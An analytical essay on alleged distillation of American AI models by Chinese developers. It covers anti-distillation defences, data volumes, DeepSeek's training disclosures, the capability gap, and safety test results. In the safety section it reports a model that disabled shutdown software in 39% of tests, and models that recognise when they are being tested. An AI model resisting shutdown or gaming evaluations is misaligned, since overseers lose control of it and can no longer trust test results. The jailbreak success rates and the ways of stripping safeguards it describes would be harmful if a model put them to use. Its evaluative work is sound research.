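A defence has to hinder the student model without making the teacher worse for customers. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), existing methods of spoiling traces are impractical because they also make the teacher significantly worse. The paper proposes rewriting the trace after the teacher has finished reasoning, so that the changes need not affect the teacher's accuracy. The rewritten trace can be harder to learn from, or it can carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student picks up in training and later reproduces.

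The finding by Javaheri and colleagues weakens the case for spoiling traces, because a student model trained on them may recover through reinforcement learning. They suggest that defences applied to whole batches of responses could work better than those applied to each response separately.

Watermarks are meant to detect distillation rather than prevent it. They could provide the public evidence missing from this dispute, because anyone who knew the pattern could test a Chinese open-weight model for it. The main danger is false alarms. Ma and colleagues say that earlier watermarks, which mostly relied on the frequencies of individual tokens, produced enough false alarms for an accused developer to plausibly deny the accusation. They report that their own watermarks can be detected reliably with essentially no false alarms.

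Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model had learned from marked text, but not how its developer obtained that text. Since Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' reasoning traces, they would have to watermark the summaries or final answers, which would alter the text every customer receives.

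## How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The value of the new defences depends on how much Chinese developers were gaining from American models. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, an unnamed US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it is only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

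Public claims vary just as widely. In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, which is weaker than the official's claim. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of that rise and that Chinese companies would not suffer greatly without it. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' output, so Beren has some experience with the method and some reason to defend it.

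Part of the disagreement is about what "main reason" means. A developer might have Claude write 100,000 worked solutions instead of paying experts to write them. If the developer could have hired the experts and finished a similar model a few months later, distillation saved time and money but is not the main reason the model is good. The official's claim is right only if Chinese models would be much worse without the output of American models.

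### The Reuters review

On 17 November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government papers. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models.

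Three of the papers show what this looks like in practice.

| Authors and date | American model | What it supplied | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, November 2024 | OpenAI's o1, with GPT-4o mini as translator | About 5,000 answers, which became 10,750 examples in two languages | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Alibaba, April 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Training material in languages other than Chinese | Smaller Qwen models |
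| Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, February 2026 | GPT-4o | Plans for coordinating agents on programming problems | A smaller model that organises such work |

The Alibaba paper is the most telling, because one of the accused companies published it. Months before the late 2025 campaign described in the joint advisory, Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had trained Qwen models on OpenAI's output. But the paper concerns small models, and it doesn't show that Alibaba trained its best ones the same way.

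The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on the method could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in the summer and found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation found that some Chinese researchers were also working on ways to distil without detection, many of them at institutions linked to the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These papers are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence about Kimi or DeepSeek, which other people built.

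Public documents probably miss the conduct that matters most, because a company that trained its best model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's rules, would be unlikely to say so in a paper. They also over-represent cheap academic projects. The Meituan team used GPT-4o, which was almost two years old by then, while the companies in the joint advisory allegedly used the newest models they could access. And papers describe what a team tried, which doesn't establish what went into a product or what share of the product's training examples came from an American model.

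Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but that its documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

### The volume in proportion

The companies' own counts allow a rough estimate of how much text was involved. Anthropic's February report covered 16 million exchanges but did not say how long they were. A question with a short answer might come to 1,000 tokens, and one with a long reasoning trace to 10,000. On those assumptions, the total is between

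16,000,000 × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

and

16,000,000 × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens.

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The exchanges would equal 0.1% to 1.1% of one model's pretraining text, and they were split among three developers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, which would halve these percentages.

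The comparison looks very different when made with the data that developers use late in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, lists 804,745 fine-tuning examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

| | Exchanges or examples | Tokens | Compared with V3's pretraining text | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, reported February 2026 | 16 million | 16–160 billion | 0.1–1.1% | 4–37 times |
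| DeepSeek's part of that | 150,000 | 0.15–1.5 billion | 0.001–0.01% | 3–35% |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion–1.5 trillion | 1–10% | 35–350 times |
| R1's fine-tuning set | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 0.03% | – |

These are upper limits, because one programming task can take an agent dozens of exchanges and developers discard poor responses. Even so, the three developers had access to far more text than DeepSeek needed to fine-tune R1.

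R1's fine-tuning set was only 0.03% of the size of V3's pretraining text, but DeepSeek considered it indispensable. A small set can matter this much because pretraining and fine-tuning have different effects. In pretraining, a model learns to continue every kind of text, including wrong answers and careless arguments. Afterwards it can often solve a problem, but not reliably. Fine-tuning trains it to give the better kind of answer more consistently. The developer also runs this stage separately, so the trillions of pretraining tokens do not dilute the examples.

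The three developers cannot have got most of their models' general knowledge from Claude, because 160 billion tokens is far too little. They could have got a large share of their examples for the last stages of training from it, but whether they did depends on which responses they kept and what other examples they had. The number of exchanges doesn't measure the quality of the responses, and a thousand excellent solutions to hard programming problems may improve a model more than a million routine ones.

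### What DeepSeek has published about its data

Of the six companies in the advisory, DeepSeek has most directly addressed how much its models owe to distillation, partly because *Nature*'s referees asked. The journal published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues) in September 2025, and DeepSeek gave more detail about its data in the accompanying documents.

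DeepSeek says it pretrained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that a developer generates with a model for training). It has acknowledged that those pages included OpenAI-generated text, but says it did not deliberately add any in the last phase of pretraining.

DeepSeek then trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning, and a program checked its answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

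R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable solutions, had people and DeepSeek-V3 tidy them up, and used them as the first fine-tuning examples. Later, an intermediate version of R1 wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation. DeepSeek-V3 also did much of the grading. By this account, DeepSeek's own models did all three jobs that a distiller might give to Claude: writing answers, writing out reasoning and grading.

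The scores at each stage show where examples mattered. All are percentages.

| Stage | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| After fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
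| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

In mathematics, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero, which had seen no examples. The gap was much larger in code editing and general chat, though R1-Zero's untidy writing may account for some of it. DeepSeek also said it had not used reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. So a developer in DeepSeek's position in early 2025 would have gained least from an American model's mathematics and most from its programming. Several later campaigns reportedly targeted programming.

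DeepSeek has denied that R1 copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed DeepSeek's paper on R1, could not be completely sure it was true, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such examples.

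That seems a fair assessment of the reasoning, but DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody can check the rest. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critical commentary on the study, complains of "opaque training data disclosure". The denial also covers only reasoning examples, not the other 200,000, some of which DeepSeek took from V3's fine-tuning set.

R1-Zero's success may also be partly due to American text on the web, because reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, explains that if the correct answer is among the base model's 15 most likely answers, training can make it the most likely one. The article adds that V3-Base may have produced good answers because of the data DeepSeek scraped from the web, possibly including other models'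 outputs.

DeepSeek tested this possibility with an older model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B. It was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The method evidently works without leaked reasoning traces from o1. But the web already contained many of ChatGPT's step-by-step answers by then, and the model's score was still far below 77.9%.

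DeepSeek's later disclosures leave more room for doubt. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it also uses proprietary datasets from third-party providers, under signed agreements. Anthropic has said that some vendors sell recorded conversations with Claude. A developer could acquire American models' outputs this way, perhaps unknowingly, though there is no evidence that DeepSeek did.

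For V4, DeepSeek says it filtered mass-produced machine text out of its web data, which should have reduced this indirect learning. Distillation is still central to V4, but the teachers were DeepSeek's own specialist models, trained separately in fields such as mathematics and coding and then distilled into a single model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned each specialist on what *DeepSeek-V4* calls "high-quality, domain-specific data", a description that would fit examples from Claude as well as from DeepSeek's staff.

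### What a student gains from a teacher

Early research suggested that distilling a rival's model brought only superficial gains. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters scored the models' answers highly, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style and had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The researchers concluded that developers would do better to build stronger base models.

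Those models learned from short answers, and results improved greatly once the teacher models' answers included long reasoning. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples from R1, without reinforcement learning, and one of them, based on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and that version scored only 47.0%. This is probably the best published evidence for Washington's view, because copying a stronger model gave a much better result than long and expensive reinforcement learning. Copying also saves computing power, which the chip controls are meant to make scarce.

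None of the students matched R1's score of 79.8%. The Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 69.7% with 14 billion, so the same training data helped larger models far more. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Experiments from 2026 with small student models measure how much of the benefit of distillation comes from the teacher's reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* compared students trained on full reasoning traces with students trained only on final answers. *The Distillation Game* made a similar comparison with the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K,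 a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, which is much harder.

| Student | Experiment | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, traces | MATH, answers only | MATH, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | *Trace Rewriting* | 4.2 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | *Trace Rewriting* | 5.2 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | *Trace Rewriting* | 6.1 | 74.9 | 10.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | *The Distillation Game* | 3.4 | 51.8–54.8 | 11.3 | 12.1–16.3 |

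Training on the traces greatly improved the students' results on easy problems. On hard problems, it helped the Llama students little but the Qwen student a great deal, even though the Qwen model is half the size of the larger Llama. This is presumably because the Qwen model had learned more mathematics in pretraining.

The contrast between traces and answers probably overstates what a particular teacher contributes, because worked solutions from almost any competent source would teach a student to work a problem out before answering. Before any of this training, the student in *The Distillation Game* solved only 0.76% of the school-level problems. This suggests it had not learned how to present an answer. Meta reports that its own fine-tuned version of the same model solves about 78%.

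A student model can also be too small to match its teacher. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a teacher that answered each question by making between 3 and 85 calls to a model, arranged in a branching pattern. The teacher nearly always improved with more calls. A student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear trend and stayed below the teacher, however the researchers varied the amount and mix of data or the length of training, but a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher.

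Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so size is not the constraint, but Moonshot had to build and pretrain a model that large before Claude's answers could be of much use. It is also unclear how far results from small student models apply to a model already close to its teacher's level, which has less to learn and so probably gains less from each example.

### What Chinese developers could do without it

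Beren argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that reinforcement learning then produces the large improvements. A developer without a teacher model could have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the successful attempts, which works but uses more computing power. It could also pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American companies spend billions of dollars on this, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese companies couldn't hire their own experts. On this view, Chinese companies distil because models are far cheaper and less trouble than people.

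R1-Zero supports this argument for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. So does Javaheri and colleagues' finding that partial data can be almost as useful as full traces when reinforcement learning follows. The argument is weaker for long programming tasks and tasks without a clear right answer. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that fine-tuning examples were crucial for tasks that are hard to score reliably.

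Beren also says that the main bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are a varied supply of tasks and a reliable way to score attempts, and that developers have to build these themselves. But a strong model can help with both, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using Claude for both. If that is right, they used an American model for the work Beren considers hardest, and counting copied answers would understate how much distillation helped them.

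Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefits may accumulate, because a company that distils a better model today starts the next one from a better position. This is plausible, since DeepSeek used V3 to help train R1. Such accumulation would also make distillation's contribution harder to isolate, because a company could stop querying Claude and still benefit from what its earlier models had learned.

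Distillation contributed little to other improvements. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a new design that, when processing a million tokens of text, needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did and a tenth of the memory for storing what it has read. The smaller V4 model uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, yet its base version scored higher on most of DeepSeek's tests. These are the company's own measurements, though anyone can download the models and check many of them. Claude could have helped engineers write the code for such a design, but a model does not acquire a new architecture by training on Claude's answers. The results therefore support the claim that engineering, algorithms and model design contributed a good deal.

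### How large the gap is

The US official assumes that the gap has narrowed, which is true over some periods but not others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index makes the race look closer. It states that the gap "has effectively closed" and that US and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the May 2023 gap at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. Because the earlier range is in percentage points rather than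 percent, the figures show the direction of change better than its size.

A lead of 2.7% and a lag of seven months can both be accurate, because a small difference in score may take months of work to close. The lag in months also depends on how it is measured. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in March. China is five months behind if measured from the weaker American model, three months if measured from the stronger one, and about four if measured from a straight line between the two. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

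The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed most sharply early on. According to Stanford, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. The joint advisory dates the first distillation campaign to late 2024, and the American models it lists that existed by then were not reasoning models. The evidence suggests that R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. If so, distillation was probably not the main reason for the advance that first alarmed Washington.

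Since then the gap does not seem to have narrowed much. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind the best closed ones. For the period from January 2026, it put the average gap at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 was three to six months behind. The agencies say at least five Chinese companies were distilling American models during some of this time.

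Supporters of the US view could reply that Chinese developers must have had some advantage to keep pace with American ones, because they have fewer resources. CNAS notes that they have less computing power, and Stanford found that private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. Distillation may be that advantage, but so may more efficient designs, smuggled chips or the ease of following someone who has already shown what works, and the size of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show which it was.

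### What the defences should change

The defences of October and November 2026 offer a rough test. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress and American companies have really cut it off, Chinese models should start to fall behind. Suppose they are now g months behind and improve at a fraction r of the American speed. After t months, the gap will be

g + (1 − r)t

months. If losing access to American outputs cut Chinese progress in half, a gap of seven months would become 13 after a year, close to the largest that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. If it slowed progress by only a tenth, the gap would be 8.2 months, and nobody could tell that from the usual variation between releases.

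The effect would also take time to appear. Chinese developers still have whatever they collected before the defences were in place, and they will have used it to train models released in early 2027. A clear result is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Even then, a wider gap could have other causes. The US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, almost at the same time as OpenAI described its new defences. American companies may also speed up, since better models help them develop the next ones. The gap in each skill would be more informative than the overall gap. A shortage of chips should slow Chinese models in every skill, whereas a shortage of American outputs should do most harm to the skills that distillers sought and that programs cannot easily score, such as long programming tasks and work with many tools, and least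 harm to competition mathematics.

If the gap stays the same, distillation may have mattered less than Washington believes, or the defences may not be working. Distillers could have switched to less protected models, bought recorded conversations, or made do with answers and summaries. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need reliable figures for how much American output Chinese developers are still getting. So far, only the American companies have published figures.

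The Chinese companies could settle much of this question themselves. Moonshot, for instance, could fine-tune the same base model twice, once with all its examples from American models and once without them. It could then give both versions the same reinforcement learning and publish their scores, though it would first have to admit to having such examples.

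## Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

American companies call unauthorised distillation dangerous as well as unfair. In February Anthropic wrote that models built this way were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop American models from helping people to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. In October it made a more modest claim, that such models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". The later claim is about what some developers did rather than what distillation does to a model, so it could be true even if distillation had no effect on safeguards.

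The full argument has four steps:

1. The student acquires abilities that people could use to do serious harm.
2. It does not acquire the teacher's safeguards.
3. Its developer adds safeguards, but weaker ones.
4. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards that remain.

Nobody seriously disputes that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Some safeguards are filters that run as separate programs on the provider's servers, and someone who runs the model on their own machines can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the model, and further training can remove them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

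There is also decent evidence that a student model can pick up dangerous skills. Anthropic accused Z.AI of distilling hacking skills, and OpenAI found that student models learned more about defensive security work from exact reasoning traces than from summaries. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes experiments in which training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed part of the gap in harmful abilities between the two.

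The teacher model's safeguards can limit how much a distilled model learns about hacking, because a teacher that refuses to hack provides few examples of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If so, a shortage of such examples could be one reason.

That leaves the two middle steps, on which the case against distillation in particular depends.

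### What passes from teacher to student

A distiller can't copy a provider's filters, because they are not part of the model. When a filter blocks a request, the distiller gets an error or a refusal and learns nothing about how the filter classified it.

The student model could learn to refuse from the teacher model, but only if its training examples include refusals. A developer who asks the teacher for help with ordinary programming will rarely get a refusal, and will probably delete the few that come back because they are useless as worked solutions. Without them, the training set has no refusals for the student to learn from.

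A developer can also choose which kinds of caution to copy, as DeepSeek allegedly did when it had Claude write politically safe versions of sensitive questions.

An experiment with a Chinese teacher and an American student supports this account. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored model. They then asked both models 76 politically sensitive questions about China, each matched with a similar question about another country. Four American models scored the answers for censorship on a scale from 0 to 100.

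| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | 45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training on DeepSeek's output | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The student model got better at finance without becoming more censored. By the same logic, a model trained on Claude's programming outputs would not pick up Claude's refusals about bioweapons and would keep roughly the habits it had before. This comparison calls for some caution, because avoiding questions about Tiananmen is different from refusing to help build a weapon. Yu and colleagues also work for CTGT, a start-up that markets its models to financial companies and benefits if customers stop worrying about Chinese teacher models.

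Some refusals may spread between companies by accident. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that models refuse some harmful requests even before their developers train them to chat. They may have learned this from web pages that contained ChatGPT's refusals. The older model LLaMA 1 learned only from text that predates ChatGPT, and chat training seems to have created new mechanisms for refusing in it instead of just strengthening existing ones.

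A distiller who keeps every refusal from the original model might still end up with a less safe model. When researchers trained three small open models on a stronger model's safe refusals to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts, all three became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the borderline refusals from the training set reduced or reversed this effect.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

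A teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* reports that an Anthropic study found this effect. In one experiment, researchers made a teacher favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal far more often. A teacher with harmful tendencies could pass them on in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with obvious bad associations.

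If caution spread this easily, a model trained on Claude's computer programs might absorb some of Claude's reluctance to do harm. But the effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and the mathematics suggests why. Suppose that both start with parameters θ₀, and that training the trait into the teacher changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. For any prompt, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how small changes in the parameters affect the output. One small step of training the student to match that output, with a squared-error loss, changes its parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is a positive multiple of

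Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the training step never moves the student away from the teacher's new trait, and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompt is about. If the student starts from a different model than the teacher, the same parameter can have a different effect, so matching the teacher's numbers doesn't particularly push the student towards preferring owls.

Moonshot and DeepSeek pretrain their own base models, so there is little reason to expect those models to pick up Claude's caution, or any hidden flaws it has, by this route. The models can still copy habits visible in Claude's text.

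### How Chinese models did in safety tests

Outsiders can test whether Chinese developers add weaker safeguards of their own. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published results for DeepSeek's models in September 2025. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro for FAR.AI, a research organisation. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and within a week it and Britain's AI Security Institute released the jointly written *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports a comparison by the company Holistic AI.

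In the table, an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. The last column gives the joint advisory's position on each model.

| Tester | Chinese model | How its safeguards did | Comparison | Does the advisory link it to distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | US models complied with 8% | Yes, R1 |
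| Holistic AI | MiniMax M2 | Very resistant to jailbreaks | More resistant than GPT | Yes |
| Holistic AI | Kimi and Qwen models | Role-play jailbreaks worked more than 70% of the time | Weaker than M2 | Yes, both families |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refused every direct request, but 98–100% of attacks succeeded | None | No |
| CAISI, 2026 | Z.AI GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks | Answered more sensitive biology questions than US models | Only Z.AI's models in general |
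| UK AISI and CAISI, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Did not prevent exploit writing or simulated network attacks | No refusal rates given | Yes |

The gap between 94% and 8% may not be entirely due to how the companies trained their models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, while outsiders can use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only through services that may add their own filters. However, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* also lists gpt-oss among the comparison models, and its weights come without OpenAI's filters. The article gives compliance rates of 5% to 12% for the American models. If gpt-oss was in that range, an open-weight model can have much stronger built-in refusals than DeepSeek's models had.

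CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 has the same imbalance, and it is explicit. CAISI ran the American models with the filters that the public gets and the Chinese models with none, as they would run on a user's own server. This is a sensible way to compare the products' risks, but it may make the Chinese companies' safety training look worse, relative to the Americans', than it is. Z.AI's own service could also have filters that CAISI never encountered. On biology, CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

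GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Its main weakness was that it refused malicious requests only when the malice was obvious. It would not help users who said they intended to commit a crime, but it would write exploits when simply asked to. Legitimate security researchers make such requests too, so blocking them all would frustrate some honest customers.

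DeepSeek V4 Pro had a similar but more extreme problem. It refused every harmful request made directly, which shows that DeepSeek had trained it to refuse, but jailbreaks easily got past that training. One jailbreak that users had publicly shared for an earlier model, V3.2, worked unchanged on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a known weakness. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so any filters there failed too. They did not try the same attacks on an American model, so the test shows that V4 Pro's safeguards were poor but not how much poorer they were than Claude's.

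The Kimi K3 assessment measured hacking ability more than safeguards. K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. On average it got through 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 on average. K3 did not refuse the tasks, but the results don't show how often the public versions of the American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off those companies' filters to measure ability.

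All these results may make the models look safer than they are, because models often recognise when someone is testing them. In an evaluation described by The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of this awareness and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%, so the problem affects American results at least as much.

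Together, the tests support the claim that several Chinese developers release models with weaker safeguards than American models, though MiniMax M2 is a clear exception.

### Did distillation weaken them?

Weak safeguards in a distilled model don't show that distillation weakened them, because a developer that trains without a teacher model can neglect safety too. Separating the two causes would require training one copy of a base model on Claude's output and another on examples from elsewhere, giving both the same safety training, and comparing their refusals. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of the models in the dispute.

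Chinese researchers tested several open models before and after DeepSeek had trained them on R1's output, and reported that distillation harmed their safety. This is evidence that fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning can weaken refusals a student already has. But the teacher was R1, whose refusals were weak, and the students were small models that had already had some safety training. A company like Moonshot can do its main safety training after distillation, so that less subsequent training could undo it.

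American companies add safeguards to the models they distil from their own, so distillation doesn't prevent a developer from making a safe model. The steps the developer takes afterwards seem to matter more.

A company accused of distilling on a huge scale can still release a model that is hard to jailbreak. In February Anthropic attributed more than 80 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, but MiniMax's M2 resisted jailbreaks well, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 hardly resisted at all. This comparison suggests that more distillation doesn't necessarily mean weaker safeguards, though two companies are a tiny sample and Anthropic's counts may not cover the data that went into these models.

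DeepSeek's later record also fits poorly with the claim that distillation causes models to lose their safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic accused the company of distilling Claude heavily. In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The new model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning, though in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun tested how the model behaves as an agent, not whether it helps criminals, so the improvement may not extend to jailbreaks.

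General neglect of safety work explains weak safeguards at least as well as distillation does. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the time of release. The review includes Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which the joint advisory does not accuse, and starts more than three years before the earliest campaign in the advisory. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but there is little sign that the rest of the industry took more care than the accused distillers.

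Distillation could still contribute to weak safeguards indirectly. A company that gets a dangerous ability from a competitor's model can skip the months of study needed to develop it, and so may not learn how to control it. This is plausible, and it fits Anthropic's October wording better than its February prediction, but none of these tests measures companies' incentives.

### Blaming distillation or open weights

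A critic could accept all the test results and still think the companies are wrong to focus on distillation. A downloadable model that can break into a company's network, and will do so for anyone, would be just as dangerous if it had learned to hack entirely through its developer's own reinforcement learning as if it had been trained on Claude's output. A distilled model would be much less dangerous if it were available only through a well-filtered API. On this view, the safety argument is an argument against releasing capable open-weight models with weak safeguards, whatever their origin.

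That objection seems right about the danger of an existing model. It also applies to American developers. *Illusory Safety* found that leading models that customers can fine-tune, including American ones, complied with most harmful requests after malicious fine-tuning. It also warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, whereas the provider of a closed model can at least withdraw the fine-tuning service. In a June report on Chinese AI, CNAS (2026) argues for judging the risk of Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. That standard would treat a distilled and an undistilled model of equal ability as equally risky.

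Anthropic also warns that foreign developers could feed distilled abilities into military and surveillance systems. The danger there comes from the abilities themselves. Safeguards matter little, because a military that runs its own model decides what the model refuses.

The companies' best reply is that distillation means dangerous models are released sooner. Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and the FBI all say that it significantly shortens development times. Even a few months can matter in computer security, because software makers can use the leading closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a comparable model for free. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. If Z.AI would have needed six months to match Opus 4.6 without distillation, defenders lost two months, a third of the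 time they would otherwise have had, but if it would have needed only four and a half, they lost about two weeks.

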